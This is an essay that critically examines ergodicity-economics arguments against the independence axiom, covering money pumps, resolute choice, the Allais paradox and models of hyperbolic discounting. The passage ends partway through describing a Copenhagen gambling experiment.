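A person who accepts additive bets and refuses compounding ones may have changed her utility function, or she may have kept the same one and used a different policy for each series. Ihor Kendiukhov argued for the first description in *On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 LessWrong post. Building on Peters's work, he holds that an agent should change the function she uses to evaluate bets when her wealth starts to change in a different way. Under the independence axiom, her ranking of two gambles can't depend on what else is packaged with them, so he would drop the axiom. Several commenters replied that his agent changes only her policy, which the axiom allows.

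If the readers are right, someone still has to specify a utility function separately from the decision problem, but if Kendiukhov is right, the agent can derive it from the problem once she has decided that she wants growth.

### One utility function, two futures

A woman has $100, and her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth. She may take one bet that gives her an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50. If nothing else will happen to her money, she refuses, because ending with $160 or $50 at even odds is only as good to her as having about $89 for certain.

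Now suppose she is about to receive $1,000 in wages. She will have $1,100 if she doesn't bet. Betting will leave her with $1,160 or $1,050, which is as good to her as getting about $1,104 for sure, so she accepts. Suppose instead that she has no wages coming, but an investment will multiply whatever she has by 11. She will again have $1,100 if she doesn't bet, but betting will leave her with $1,760 or $550, which is only as good to her as about $984 for sure, so she refuses.

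Her utility for final wealth is the same in both cases, though an observer who saw only the bet would think her bold in one and timid in the other. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* describes such behavior as "a context-dependent policy derived from a fixed utility function". Another commenter imagines someone whose utility is linear in money except for a jump at a gain of $1,000. An even chance of winning $999 or losing $1,000 is a slightly bad bet for her. If she can also bet $10 on a fair coin tomorrow, today's bet becomes a good one, because winning it would give her a chance of reaching the jump.

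Kendiukhov replied that such examples start from a utility function someone has stipulated, whereas ergodicity economics derives one from the wealth process. He also denied that an agent with logarithmic utility and an agent who follows ergodicity economics always choose alike. They do when every bet compounds. When bets add, ergodicity economics uses a linear function, so its agent values the $60 bet at its average of $5 however rich she is, while the woman with logarithmic utility values the same bet differently depending on her wealth.

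| Wealth | Value of the bet under the linear rule | Value under logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5.00 | −$10.56 |
| $300 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $5.00 | $3.49 |
| $10,000 | $5.00 | $4.85 |

The first commenter answered that the two agents converge when bets are small compared with wealth, since a short enough piece of the logarithm is nearly straight. With $100, a hundred bets that each win 60 cents or lose 50 cents are worth $4.86 to the woman, almost their full average of $5. In a long favourable series, her wealth will probably rise, so each bet becomes smaller relative to it. But Kendiukhov is right that this convergence doesn't make the agents identical. At $100 they make opposite choices about the $60 bet, and other wealth processes would make them differ more.

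### When the money can run out

The commenter's better argument was that the woman with logarithmic utility serves growth more faithfully than the linear rule does. Two losses in a row would take all her money, leaving nothing to grow. The linear rule is safe only if a lender will always cover her losses. *Ergodicity economics a primer* includes simulation code for additive bets, with a setting for whether a player who runs out of money continues in debt or stays at zero.

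Suppose nobody will lend to her, so she must stop once she has less than $50. If she accepts every bet she can, she will get stuck with $40 or less about three times in four, no matter how many rounds she is offered. In the other quarter of cases, her wealth keeps growing by about $5 a round.

Under Peters and Adamou's more basic criterion, one option is better only if it is almost certain to leave her richer in the end. Here, the probability that betting leaves her richer than keeping her $100 approaches about a quarter, and the probability of the reverse approaches about three quarters. Neither option meets the criterion, so it ranks neither above the other, even though the linear rule based on it favors betting.

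Logarithmic utility does give an answer, which depends on the horizon. She refuses a single bet when she has $100. But if there will be ten thousand rounds, she can plan to quit for good if her wealth ever falls to $60 or less. She has about one chance in six of never falling that far, in which case she will probably finish with around $50,000. This plan is as good to her as having about $140, so she should take the first bet. The longer series has changed her policy but not her utility function, as the readers would expect.

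### Lotteries with no common scale

Another commenter thought that ergodicity economics breaks the completeness axiom, which requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries. For example, one bet has an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. Another has a 99 per cent chance of multiplying the bettor's wealth by 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.0001 per cent of it. The ergodicity transformation is linear for the first bet, which gains an average of $0.50 a round, and logarithmic for the second, which has an average growth rate of about 4.56 a round. Almost everyone would choose the second bet, but the two numbers don't support that choice because one is in dollars and the other is a growth rate.

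Kendiukhov answered that one should apply a different transformation to each lottery. This gives each lottery a score but provides no way to compare the scores. Lawson's axioms have a similar gap, because the axiom that makes the agent care about growth measures both options in any pair on a single scale.

The criterion of eventually being richer favours the second bet, but it fails when chance decides which process she gets. Suppose she can let a coin toss decide whether her savings grow by 2 or 4 per cent a year forever, or take 3 per cent for certain. Whichever she picks, she has an even chance of ending up ahead, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Calling them equally good does not solve the problem. By the same reasoning, a certain 3 per cent would be as good as a 90 per cent chance of 4 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of 2, and also as good as a lottery with those chances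 reversed. The two lotteries would then be equally good, which nobody believes.

This case violates independence, though only mildly. The criterion ranks a certain 4 per cent above a certain 3. Now suppose that in both cases she tosses a coin and gets 2 per cent on tails and either 4 or 3 on heads. Independence requires her to prefer the version with 4. But that version puts her ahead only on heads, so her chance of being ahead is only one half and the criterion no longer ranks it higher. The violation is mild because she loses the required preference without reversing it.

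A reader also asked what the agent should do if she doesn't yet know whether her future bets will add or compound. Lawson sets this question aside by assuming that she knows the process perfectly. The woman with logarithmic utility can work out an answer. If she may receive either the $1,000 in wages or the investment that multiplies her wealth by 11, she should take the $60 bet only if the chance of the wages is above about 97 per cent. An agent who follows ergodicity economics has two results, a gain of $5 if her bets add and a fall of about 11 per cent if they compound. To combine them she needs an exchange rate between dollars and growth, which she can't derive from either process.

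The same reader suggested a fixed preference that would imitate ergodicity economics in both kinds of series. The agent cares only about the infinite long run, so she compares compound growth rates first and uses the gain per round only to break ties. If she averages growth rates by probability, her ranking is complete and satisfies independence, but it violates continuity. She would choose a one-in-a-million chance of a savings account that pays interest on a single dollar over a certain $1 million every year. Ergodicity economics can therefore keep the independence axiom, but with a preference that few people would want to adopt.

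### Plans and closed-off branches

The best-known argument for the independence axiom concerns choices made in sequence. It assumes that the agent carries out the plans she makes (dynamic consistency) and that at each point she considers only what can still happen. Decision theorists call this second condition consequentialism, a term that here has nothing to do with ethics. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond showed that anyone who meets both conditions must also satisfy independence.

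In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. Now suppose she holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning. If it wins, she can choose between $1 million and a coin toss for $3 million; otherwise she gets nothing.

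Before the draw, she plans to choose the coin toss, because the whole plan gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If the draw succeeds and she ignores the possibility that it might have failed, she faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a coin toss, and she prefers the million. So she must either break her plan or let an outcome that didn't happen influence her choice, and someone who never does either cannot have preferences like hers.

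These preferences can also cost her money. Suppose her ticket gives her only the coin toss if the draw succeeds, and a dealer will then offer to swap the toss for a guaranteed $1 million. She knows she would accept, which would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less than her original ticket, so she will pay the dealer a small fee before the draw not to make the offer. She could have kept her original ticket for free by declining the swap.

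In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond restates the result in terms of regret. He borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio that brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. But if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio, so he can foresee that adding it would be a mistake. Hammond asks when a person's rankings of pairs of outcomes let her avoid foreseeable mistakes in every finite decision tree. He concludes that the rankings must be complete and transitive and must satisfy independence, along with a related condition for events whose probabilities she isn't given.

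Hammond needs a separate assumption to obtain continuity, so the agent who compares compound growth rates before anything else could pass his test. Gustafsson instead argues against her that she would pay a fixed sum for any chance of compound growth, however small, so a dealer could take her money with almost no risk of having to give her anything. Gustafsson concedes that this is only "almost" a money pump, since the agent does get a chance of something she wants.

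Kendiukhov accepts Hammond's theorem that the two conditions together imply independence, but points out that keeping one's plans may be enough to avoid exploitation. Someone who keeps her plans but lets closed-off branches influence her could violate independence without losing money to the dealer.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this strategy in a 1990 book and called it resolute choice. A resolute agent evaluates complete plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out. The woman with the ticket would plan to take the coin toss and stick to that plan when the draw succeeded, so she would have no reason to pay the dealer's fee.

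Readers of *On The Independence Axiom* raised a case in which being resolute looks sensible. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he is sure she will pay him $100 when they arrive. Once in town she is safe whether or not she pays, so if she considers only what can still happen, she will keep her money. A driver who can predict this will leave her in the desert, but he would rescue a resolute hitchhiker because he could predict that she would pay.

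Kendiukhov originally offered a second defence, sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what she will want later and plans around it. But the woman who pays the dealer not to make his offer is already planning this way. After the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that such an agent can pay for something she could have had free, Kendiukhov added a note to the essay accepting the correction.

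*Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as defences against money pumps. On the simplest version, the woman takes the coin toss even though she prefers the certain million. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about at that moment. On another version, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she wants the coin toss when the time comes. But if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against the preferences she started with.

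She might instead care about keeping to her plans, but Gustafsson asks why she should. Any reasons she had for the plan came from the prospects she faced before the draw, and some of those are gone. Having made the plan does not by itself give her a reason to follow it now. This objection seems weaker in the hitchhiker's case, where the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do and her disposition to pay saves her life. But no one predicts what the woman with the ticket will do, and by changing her mind she gives up only a plan she no longer likes.

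Kendiukhov replied that an agent who seeks growth escapes the dilemma. At every point she prefers to follow the strategy that maximises growth over her whole history, so she neither acts against her preference nor has to revise it.

This is correct for a bettor who faces a single compounding process. If she follows the Kelly rule with the multiplicative coin and reconsiders after the first toss, she will again stake a quarter of her wealth, regardless of what might have happened had the coin landed the other way. But then she keeps her plans while also ignoring closed-off branches, so she needs no resoluteness and her behavior is not an example of violating independence. One reader made much the same complaint and asked for a case in which she follows the plan even though a fresh evaluation would lead her away from it.

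Kendiukhov describes a case in which growth is supposed to violate independence. Two compound lotteries share a component C, a wealth process, and differ only in whether they give gamble A or gamble B if C doesn't happen. He says that if C compounds, the whole process compounds and the agent should judge everything by the logarithm of wealth, but if C is additive, she should use a linear function of wealth. Her preference between A and B can then depend on C.

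Suppose a coin toss decides whether our bettor enters C with her $100 or is offered the $60 bet. By Kendiukhov's reasoning, she should plan to take the bet if C is additive and refuse it if C compounds. But once she is offered the bet, C will never happen, and she has the same $100 and the same future whether C was additive or compounding. If she follows her plans, she will act differently in two situations with identical possibilities for growth. A desire for growth from here on cannot explain that, so she would need a further preference about a series she will never play. Kendiukhov's reply to Gustafsson therefore works only for the bettor who satisfies independence.

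Also, C probably doesn't set the scale for the whole lottery. When half of the agent's possible histories follow C and the other half don't, usually no single ergodicity transformation suits them all. The method then gives her no ranking, so the problem is again completeness.

Kendiukhov finds further support in updateless decision theory, whose agents choose a complete policy and don't stop caring about a possibility when they learn that it hasn't happened. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in that field, wrote in 2022 that every argument he knew for utility functions assumes that people do stop caring. But as another reader noted, an updateless agent can still have a numerical utility function over the results of whole policies. Such an agent may satisfy independence when choosing a policy, yet seem to violate it to someone who watches only a single choice.

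### Allais, Ellsberg and the safety net

Kendiukhov also argues that sensible people violate independence all the time. The standard evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1953. The first is between €1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of €1 million, a 10 per cent chance of €5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of €1 million and a 10 per cent chance of €5 million, and most people take the latter. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of €1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of €1 million too.

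Kendiukhov defends the usual answers by arguing that a person should judge her total exposure to risk. In his example, a person has a 90 per cent chance of getting C. Otherwise she gets her choice of a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve her wealth, or a safe $5,000. He says she can afford to gamble if C is $1 million, because it acts as a safety net, but should take the $5,000 if C is nothing.

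Two readers found faults in the safety net argument. One noted that she receives C only if the gamble doesn't take place, so choosing the gamble gives her a 5 per cent chance of halving her wealth whatever C is. The other noted that Allais's choices go the opposite way, since people play safe when the shared part is a million and take the risk when it is nothing. If the argument worked, it would show that the usual answers are mistaken.

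Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, although black is just as likely for anyone with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow or vice versa. In a further argument, Kendiukhov says that when bets compound, unknown odds lower the average growth rate, because growth is a concave function of the probability of winning.

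For a fixed stake, however, that function is a straight line. Suppose a woman stakes 20 per cent of her wealth on an even-money bet each round. If every ball wins, the logarithm of her wealth grows by 0.182 a round, and if every ball loses, it falls by 0.223. The average of the two is a fall of 0.020, the same as if she knew that half the balls won. Kendiukhov is right that she can't choose the best stake without knowing the odds, but she can learn them over many rounds with the same urn. If the balls either all win or all lose, she learns which from one draw and can then stake everything or nothing, whereas if she knew that half the balls won, no stake would make her wealth grow in the long run.

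Kendiukhov concludes that expected utility theory describes people, AI systems and any future superintelligence poorly, but the behavioral evidence he cites is about people.

### What counts as an outcome

Thornley defends independence against the Allais paradox by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than getting nothing when that was always likely. If these are different outcomes, the two pairs of lotteries no longer share the parts that people should ignore under independence.

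Suppose that €1 million has a utility of 10 for someone, €5 million has 12 and getting nothing has 0. If disappointment doesn't affect these utilities, the first lottery is worth 10.1 to her, so she should prefer it to the certain million. But if getting nothing after turning down a certain million has a utility of −20, the lottery is worth 9.9 and she should take the million. The second pair offers no certain million, so getting nothing still has a utility of 0. The 11 per cent chance of €1 million is then worth 1.1 and the 10 per cent chance of €5 million is worth 1.2, so she should take the chance of €5 million. She therefore makes Allais's choices while maximising expected utility.

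Kendiukhov objects that this method can excuse any behavior, much as Broome argued about circular preferences. We then can't use the axiom to predict or criticise behavior. If outcomes are only sums of money, the axiom does rule out some behavior, but people violate it.

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) illustrate the worry with an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, she takes the medium one, but offered only the small and the medium, she takes the small. This violates a basic rule that someone who chooses an option from a set should still choose it when another option is removed. A defender of the rule can redescribe each piece by its relative size and by what else was on the plate. The two plates then have no options in common,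 so her choices no longer violate the rule.

They also tried to develop the appeal to disappointment with existing formal theories of disappointment and regret, but the developed theory could preserve the independence axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, not both. The example with a utility of −20 avoids this problem only because it doesn't specify how disappointed the person would be in any other lottery. It also leaves a gap, because the theorem behind expected utility requires her to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that might leave her with "nothing after turning down a certain million" when no one had offered her a million.

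Broome answers the charge of emptiness by limiting what counts as a difference between outcomes. Two outcomes are distinct only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar principle, treating outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. On this view a painful disappointment can count as a difference, because people have reason to avoid pain, but the mere fact of having abandoned a plan doesn't. This restores the axiom's content, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin reply that such principles accept or reject a redescription as it stands, without developing it into a theory.

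Other philosophers are more favourable to redescription. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) say in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that Richard Bradley broadly endorses it and extends it in an original way to Ellsberg's urn. Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the restrictions on the utility function. He allows that, for some purposes, it may be more convenient to define utility only over material goods and revise the rule.

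A redescription can sometimes lead to a test. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay proposed offering Allais's choices with the money going to a charity and the chooser never learning how much it received. Disappointment then couldn't affect the choice, so anyone who still gave the usual answers would seem to be violating independence. Another reader said they would still give those answers. They might have had in mind a charity for which the first million mattered most, but this alone wouldn't justify the answers, because a curved utility function is compatible with independence.

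How wealth will change is a much better candidate for inclusion in an outcome than a feeling. A woman who has $150 and is about to receive $1,000 in wages is in a different position than if she had $150 in an investment that would multiply it by 11. Under logarithmic utility for final wealth, the first position is worth ln 1,150 and the second ln 1,650. Her existing utility function accounts for the difference, so nobody has to invent a new one to fit her choices. Most cases in which people appear to change utility functions between additive and compounding bets can be redescribed this way.

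A series that she could have entered but now never will, however, does not affect her prospects for growth. Two women who each have $150 and face the same bets have the same prospects, even if a coin toss could have sent one into an additive series and the other into a compounding one. A theorist who treats their positions as different outcomes would have to explain why either woman should care about the series she didn't enter.

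## Discounting as a taste or as a response to risk and growth

Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In both cases, waiting one more day would get her $10 more. As with the bettor who accepts one series and refuses another, the difference may lie in her tastes or her circumstances. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, cite experiments that found such reversals in people and pigeons.

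### Impatience as a taste

A discount function D(t) gives the weight that a person puts today on a reward that arrives after a delay of t. Economists mostly use one of two forms:

exponential: D(t) = e^(−rt)

hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

An exponential discounter takes the same percentage off a reward's remaining value for every year of delay, about 3 per cent if r is 3 per cent. A hyperbolic discounter takes a larger percentage off for the early years than for the later ones. If k is 0.1 a year, the reward loses 9 per cent of its value in the first year but only 2.5 per cent of what remains in the thirtieth. It keeps half its original value after ten years, a third after twenty and a quarter after thirty.

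The standard view is that impatience is a taste. In the model Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, a person multiplies her utility in each future period by an exponential discount function and adds up the results. Her discount rate is simply a fact about her. Samuelson called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary", but economists adopted the model almost at once.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, the taste for having utility sooner. John Rae, who made intertemporal choice a subject of its own in 1834, described both time preference and another reason for discounting. He thought that the sight of an immediate pleasure roused people to seize it, and that sailors and soldiers spent freely because their lives were uncertain.

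In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. A hyperbola fits such answers better than an exponential function.

If the hyperbola is a taste, and a person applies it anew each time she chooses, she will abandon some of her plans. With k at 0.1, $100 in twenty years is worth $33.33 to her today and $150 in thirty years is worth $37.50, so she plans to wait for the $150. Twenty years later, she can have the $100 now, but the $150 is still ten years away and worth only $75 to her, so she takes the $100. Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that, when nothing is uncertain, only exponential discounting avoids such changes of plan.

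### A reward that may disappear

In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou derived both discount functions from the risk that a promised reward never arrives. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues set out his argument step by step in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). Suppose a trust fund has promised a woman some money but may collapse before paying it. The fund's hazard rate, λ, is the chance per year that it collapses, given that it has lasted so far. If she knows λ and it never changes, the chance that the fund lasts t years is e^(−λt). If she cares only about the average amount she will get, she should multiply a sum due in t years by that chance, which makes her an exponential discounter.

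Now suppose that λ is constant but she doesn't know what it is. She thinks low rates are more likely than high ones, and her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. To find the chance that the fund lasts t years, she averages over the possible rates:

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function. If k is 0.1 a year, then out of twelve such funds she expects six to last at least ten years, four to last at least twenty and three to last at least thirty. She would rather have $100 now than $150 in ten years, because the later payment is worth only $75 to her now. But she would rather have $150 in thirty years than $100 in twenty, because the $150 is worth $37.50 to her now and the $100 is worth $33.33.

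She makes the same choices today as the woman with a hyperbolic taste, but in twenty years their choices will differ. If the fund still exists then, she will have learned that it is probably one of the safer ones. Under the updating rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022), her estimate of the hazard rate falls from 10 per cent a year to about 3.3 per cent. Three of the four funds that last twenty years also last thirty, so the $150 is then worth three quarters of its face value, or $112.50, and she keeps to her plan and waits.

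| Reason for discounting | Today: $100 in 20 years | Today: $150 in 30 years | After 20 years: $100 at once | After 20 years: $150 in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exponential taste, 3% a year | $54.88 | $60.99 | $100 | $111.12 |
| hyperbolic taste, k = 0.1 | $33.33 | $37.50 | $100 | $75.00 |
| unknown hazard, mean 0.1 | $33.33 | $37.50 | $100 | $112.50 |

Sozou's derivation therefore explains the curve we can measure today, but not a real change of mind. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that his model predicts the opposite of the reversals that interest economists, because the agent becomes more patient as time passes. They are right about new offers, since the woman would refuse at the start to wait ten years for an extra $50 but would agree after twenty years. But her ranking of two payments with fixed dates never changes. As she updates,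 she divides both values by the same probability, so the $150 is always worth 1.125 times as much to her as the $100.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that a person who updates her probabilities correctly keeps to her plans as long as her pure time preference is exponential, whatever the risk that the reward disappears. An observer sees only the sum of her time preference and the hazard rate, which falls over time if the hazard does. Death isn't an obvious example of a falling hazard, since the risk of it rises with age after childhood. Halevy suggests that people may start out unsure how frail they are and become more confident as they survive.

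The derivation is weak. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007) points out that Sozou excludes any aversion to waiting by equating a reward's value with its expected value. Suppose another woman has the same beliefs about the fund but also discounts at 2 per cent a year because she dislikes waiting. To her, $100 in twenty years is worth $22.34 today, and $150 in thirty years is worth $20.58. She chooses the $100 from the start and never regrets it. Both women face the same risk and are consistent, so the risk alone doesn't determine which payment a person should choose.

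An experimenter has to question the same people at two different times to tell Sozou's explanation from a hyperbolic taste. When Halevy wrote, every experiment he knew of had questioned people at only one time. Their answers could show a hyperbolic curve, but not whether anyone would abandon a plan.

In Reddinger's *Temptation* (2025), workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias, the extra weight people put on the present, was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. This is hard to explain as a sensible response to the risk of losing a reward, but it would make sense if people valued certainty for its own sake. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, also found that a disproportionate preference for certainty fit their data well.

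Such a preference can produce a real change of mind even when the hazard is known and constant. Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) argue that distorted probabilities may cause discount rates to fall with delay. Suppose promised money has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each year, and a man treats any chance short of certainty as a tenth smaller than it is. He values $110 in a year at 0.9 × 0.95 × $110, or about $94, so he prefers $100 now. If the payments are instead due in ten and eleven years, neither is certain, so he reduces both chances by a tenth and prefers the $110. After ten years the $100 becomes certain and he switches to it. Gustafsson's woman with the lottery ticket likewise no longer likes her plan once she can have a sum for certain. The man's reversal requires both the risk and a preference that violates the independence axiom.

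### A reward that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin show that a person or animal can have good reason to switch from one reward to another if rewards sometimes arrive sooner than expected. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries contain more calories but usually ripen later. While the bird waits, a flock of crows may eat the fruit.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and should ripen in two days, with a 40 per cent chance of ripening after one day. The blackberries are worth 112 calories and should ripen in three days, with a 40 per cent chance of ripening after one day and another 40 per cent after two. Each day there is a 50 per cent chance that the crows come before the bird can eat.

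| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| average calories at the start | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| average calories after one day, if nothing has ripened and no crows have come | 50.0 | 46.7 |

The bird should start with the blackberries, then switch to the raspberries if no fruit ripens on the first day. The blackberries were attractive partly because they might ripen that day, and that chance is now gone. The raspberries have lost the same chance, but it mattered less for them because they were due sooner anyway. Switching raises the bird's average intake, so the bird has no reason to prevent itself from doing so. The result depends on when each fruit can ripen early. If only the raspberries had a chance of ripening on the first day, a day without ripe fruit would make them less attractive instead.

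People and pigeons also change their minds when they know exactly when each reward will arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has given animals urges that suit the usual kind of uncertainty but sometimes mislead them in other situations. In experiments from the 1970s, pigeons chose between a small, early portion of food and a large, late one, and could switch before the early portion arrived. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to switch. Few pecked it often in the early rounds, and those that eventually pecked it regularly were mostly birds that had often switched from the large portion to the small one.

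This fits the idea that the birds gradually learned that following their usual urge got them less food. But a bird with an inborn taste for the present would also need time to learn what the key did, so the experiments don't separate the two explanations well. Dasgupta and Maskin propose a better test, examining the choices each species typically faces to see whether reversals are absent where early rewards are rare. Even if the test succeeded, their derivation would still start from the bird's aim of getting as many calories as possible on average, which natural selection supplies.

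### A future that is hard to see

The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that our "telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, turn this into a model of a person who cares about the future exactly as much as the present but has trouble imagining it. She forms an impression of how good a future event will be, and the impression is right on average but less precise the further away the event is. A sensible forecaster doesn't take a vague impression at face value. She moves her estimate towards μ, the average value of events of that kind:

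estimate = μ + (impression − μ)/(1 + αt)

Here α is the variance that each year of delay adds to her impressions, divided by the variance in how good such events really are. If μ is zero, her average estimate is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), which is again a hyperbola.

With α at 0.1 a year, an event worth 150 to her in thirty years seems worth 37.5 on average, and one worth 100 in twenty years seems worth 33.3. She will usually plan for the later event. After twenty years she sees the nearer event clearly, at 100, while the other still seems worth only about 75, so she will usually switch. Sozou's agent, who has the same discount function today, would have waited. The forecaster's switch is a mistake that an observer with better foresight could predict, but she can't, so she doesn't want to commit herself in advance.

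Unlike a taste for the present, this model implies that a person should wait more readily if she has relevant experience or time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a task with similar timing that resembled foraging. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think about how to divide up some work chose more patiently. The monkeys' basic taste for the present seems unlikely to have changed between two computer tasks, so this is fairly good evidence that part of what looks like impatience is confusion.

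The model can also produce the reverse of discounting. Suppose events of a certain kind are worth 60 on average, but a particular one will be worth only 40. From ten years away, that event seems worth 50, so delay makes it more attractive. A taste for earlier pleasures would not have that effect.

The model explains less about how people value an offer of $110 tomorrow, which is easy to imagine. But people may also have trouble calculating how much a delay reduces a payment's value. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave 500 people ordinary choices about delayed payments and matching choices with no delay. For example, instead of valuing $50 paid in twelve months, a participant might value $50 reduced by 4 per cent twelve times in a row and paid immediately. The correct answer to the no-delay question is $30.64, whatever her tastes.

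Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. These errors produced a hyperbolic pattern nearly as strong as the one for real delays. People who made larger errors also tended to discount real delays more hyperbolically, with a correlation of 0.34. Neither a taste for the present nor a fear of losing the reward can explain errors about money that arrives immediately. But Enke and colleagues find that these errors do not distort one common measure of present bias, in which the experimenter delays both payments by the same amount. Some taste for the present could therefore remain after we allow for mistakes.

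All these agents still have preferences. The forecaster gives her future utilities equal weight when she adds them up, and equal weighting is as much a preference as favouring the present.

### Waiting and the growth of wealth

In *Microfoundations of Discounting*, Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2019) apply ergodicity economics to the choice between an earlier and a later payment. They assume that the size and date of each payment are certain, and that a person chooses the payment that makes her wealth grow faster. Her discount function then depends on how her wealth changes and on when she can make her next choice. In the table, H is the time until the earlier payment and d is the time between the two payments.

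| | The next choice comes at a fixed date | The next choice comes with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| wealth adds | no discounting | 1/(1 + d/H) |
| wealth compounds at rate r | e^(−rd) | about e^(−rd)/(1 + d/H), if payments are small |

A day labourer who can do only one job a day, however quickly she finishes it, should take the job that pays more. If she can invest her pay at rate r until the later date, she should discount exponentially. This result requires hardly any assumptions about her preferences. At 3 per cent interest, $100 today grows to about $135 in ten years, so $150 in ten years is better. Even a very impatient person should choose the $150 if she can borrow at the same rate, because she could borrow about $111 against it today.

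A freelancer who can start her next project as soon as she finishes this one should compare earnings per day. Suppose one project pays $1,000 after 30 days and another pays $1,500 after 40, and both begin with the same 20 days of research. At the start, the larger project pays $37.50 a day and the smaller one $33.33. After the research, the smaller project pays $1,000 for ten more days of work, or $100 a day, and the larger one pays $1,500 for 20 more, or $75 a day. By the same rule, she should now switch to the smaller project. Adamou and colleagues call such a reversal "a change of circumstances and not of mind", because she prefers faster growth throughout.

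But if similar pairs of projects keep arriving, she will earn $37.50 a day by always finishing the larger one and only $33.33 a day by always switching. The rule favors switching because it measures time from the end of the research and treats $1,000 every ten days as a rate she could keep up. Someone who wanted long-run growth and looked at the whole series would stick to her plan, so growth alone doesn't explain the reversal.

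The problem is worse for very short waits. If wealth grows additively, the rule favours $100 in an hour over $2,400 in 25 hours, because $100 an hour is more than $96 an hour. Adamou and colleagues acknowledge that their model becomes less realistic as the earlier payment gets closer, since nobody can repeat such choices that often. This limitation excludes many of the cases that a theory of impatience has to explain, including the choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow.

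Their model, unlike a fixed discount function, predicts that the choice between an earlier and a later payment can depend on wealth. Suppose a woman can have $1,000 in a year or $2,500 in two years, and her wealth earns 3 per cent a year. If she has $500, the earlier payment gives a growth rate of about 1.1 a year and the later one 0.9, so she should take the $1,000. If she has $5,500, the rates are about 0.19 and 0.21, so she should wait. The choice changes when her wealth is about $2,277.

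Studies have found that richer people discount less steeply. Wealth may make people more patient, but patient people also save more, so patience may have made them rich. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some people money at random and seeing whether they became more willing to wait. Even if they did, this would not show that they wanted their wealth to grow, since someone with $500 may choose the earlier payment because her rent is due.

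## What experiments find when bets or horizons change

Researchers in Copenhagen and Brussels have given people a small stake and changed how their bets combine, to test whether people become more cautious when gains and losses compound, as ergodicity economics predicts. This costs less than giving people money at random to see whether it makes them more patient. Older experiments changed how many times people bet, or how often they learned the results.

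### The Copenhagen experiment

In 2017, researchers in Copenhagen paid people to gamble inside a brain scanner on two days. Gains and losses added up on one day and compounded on the other. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) analyses the choices of the 18 participants who remained after one was excluded for falling asleep and another for failing to learn the task.

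Each participant began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and spent an hour learning how each of nine abstract images changed that sum. On the additive day, one image always added 428 kroner and another subtracted 321. On the multiplicative day, one image multiplied the sum by 2.239 and another by 0.447. Nobody told the participants that the two days differed.

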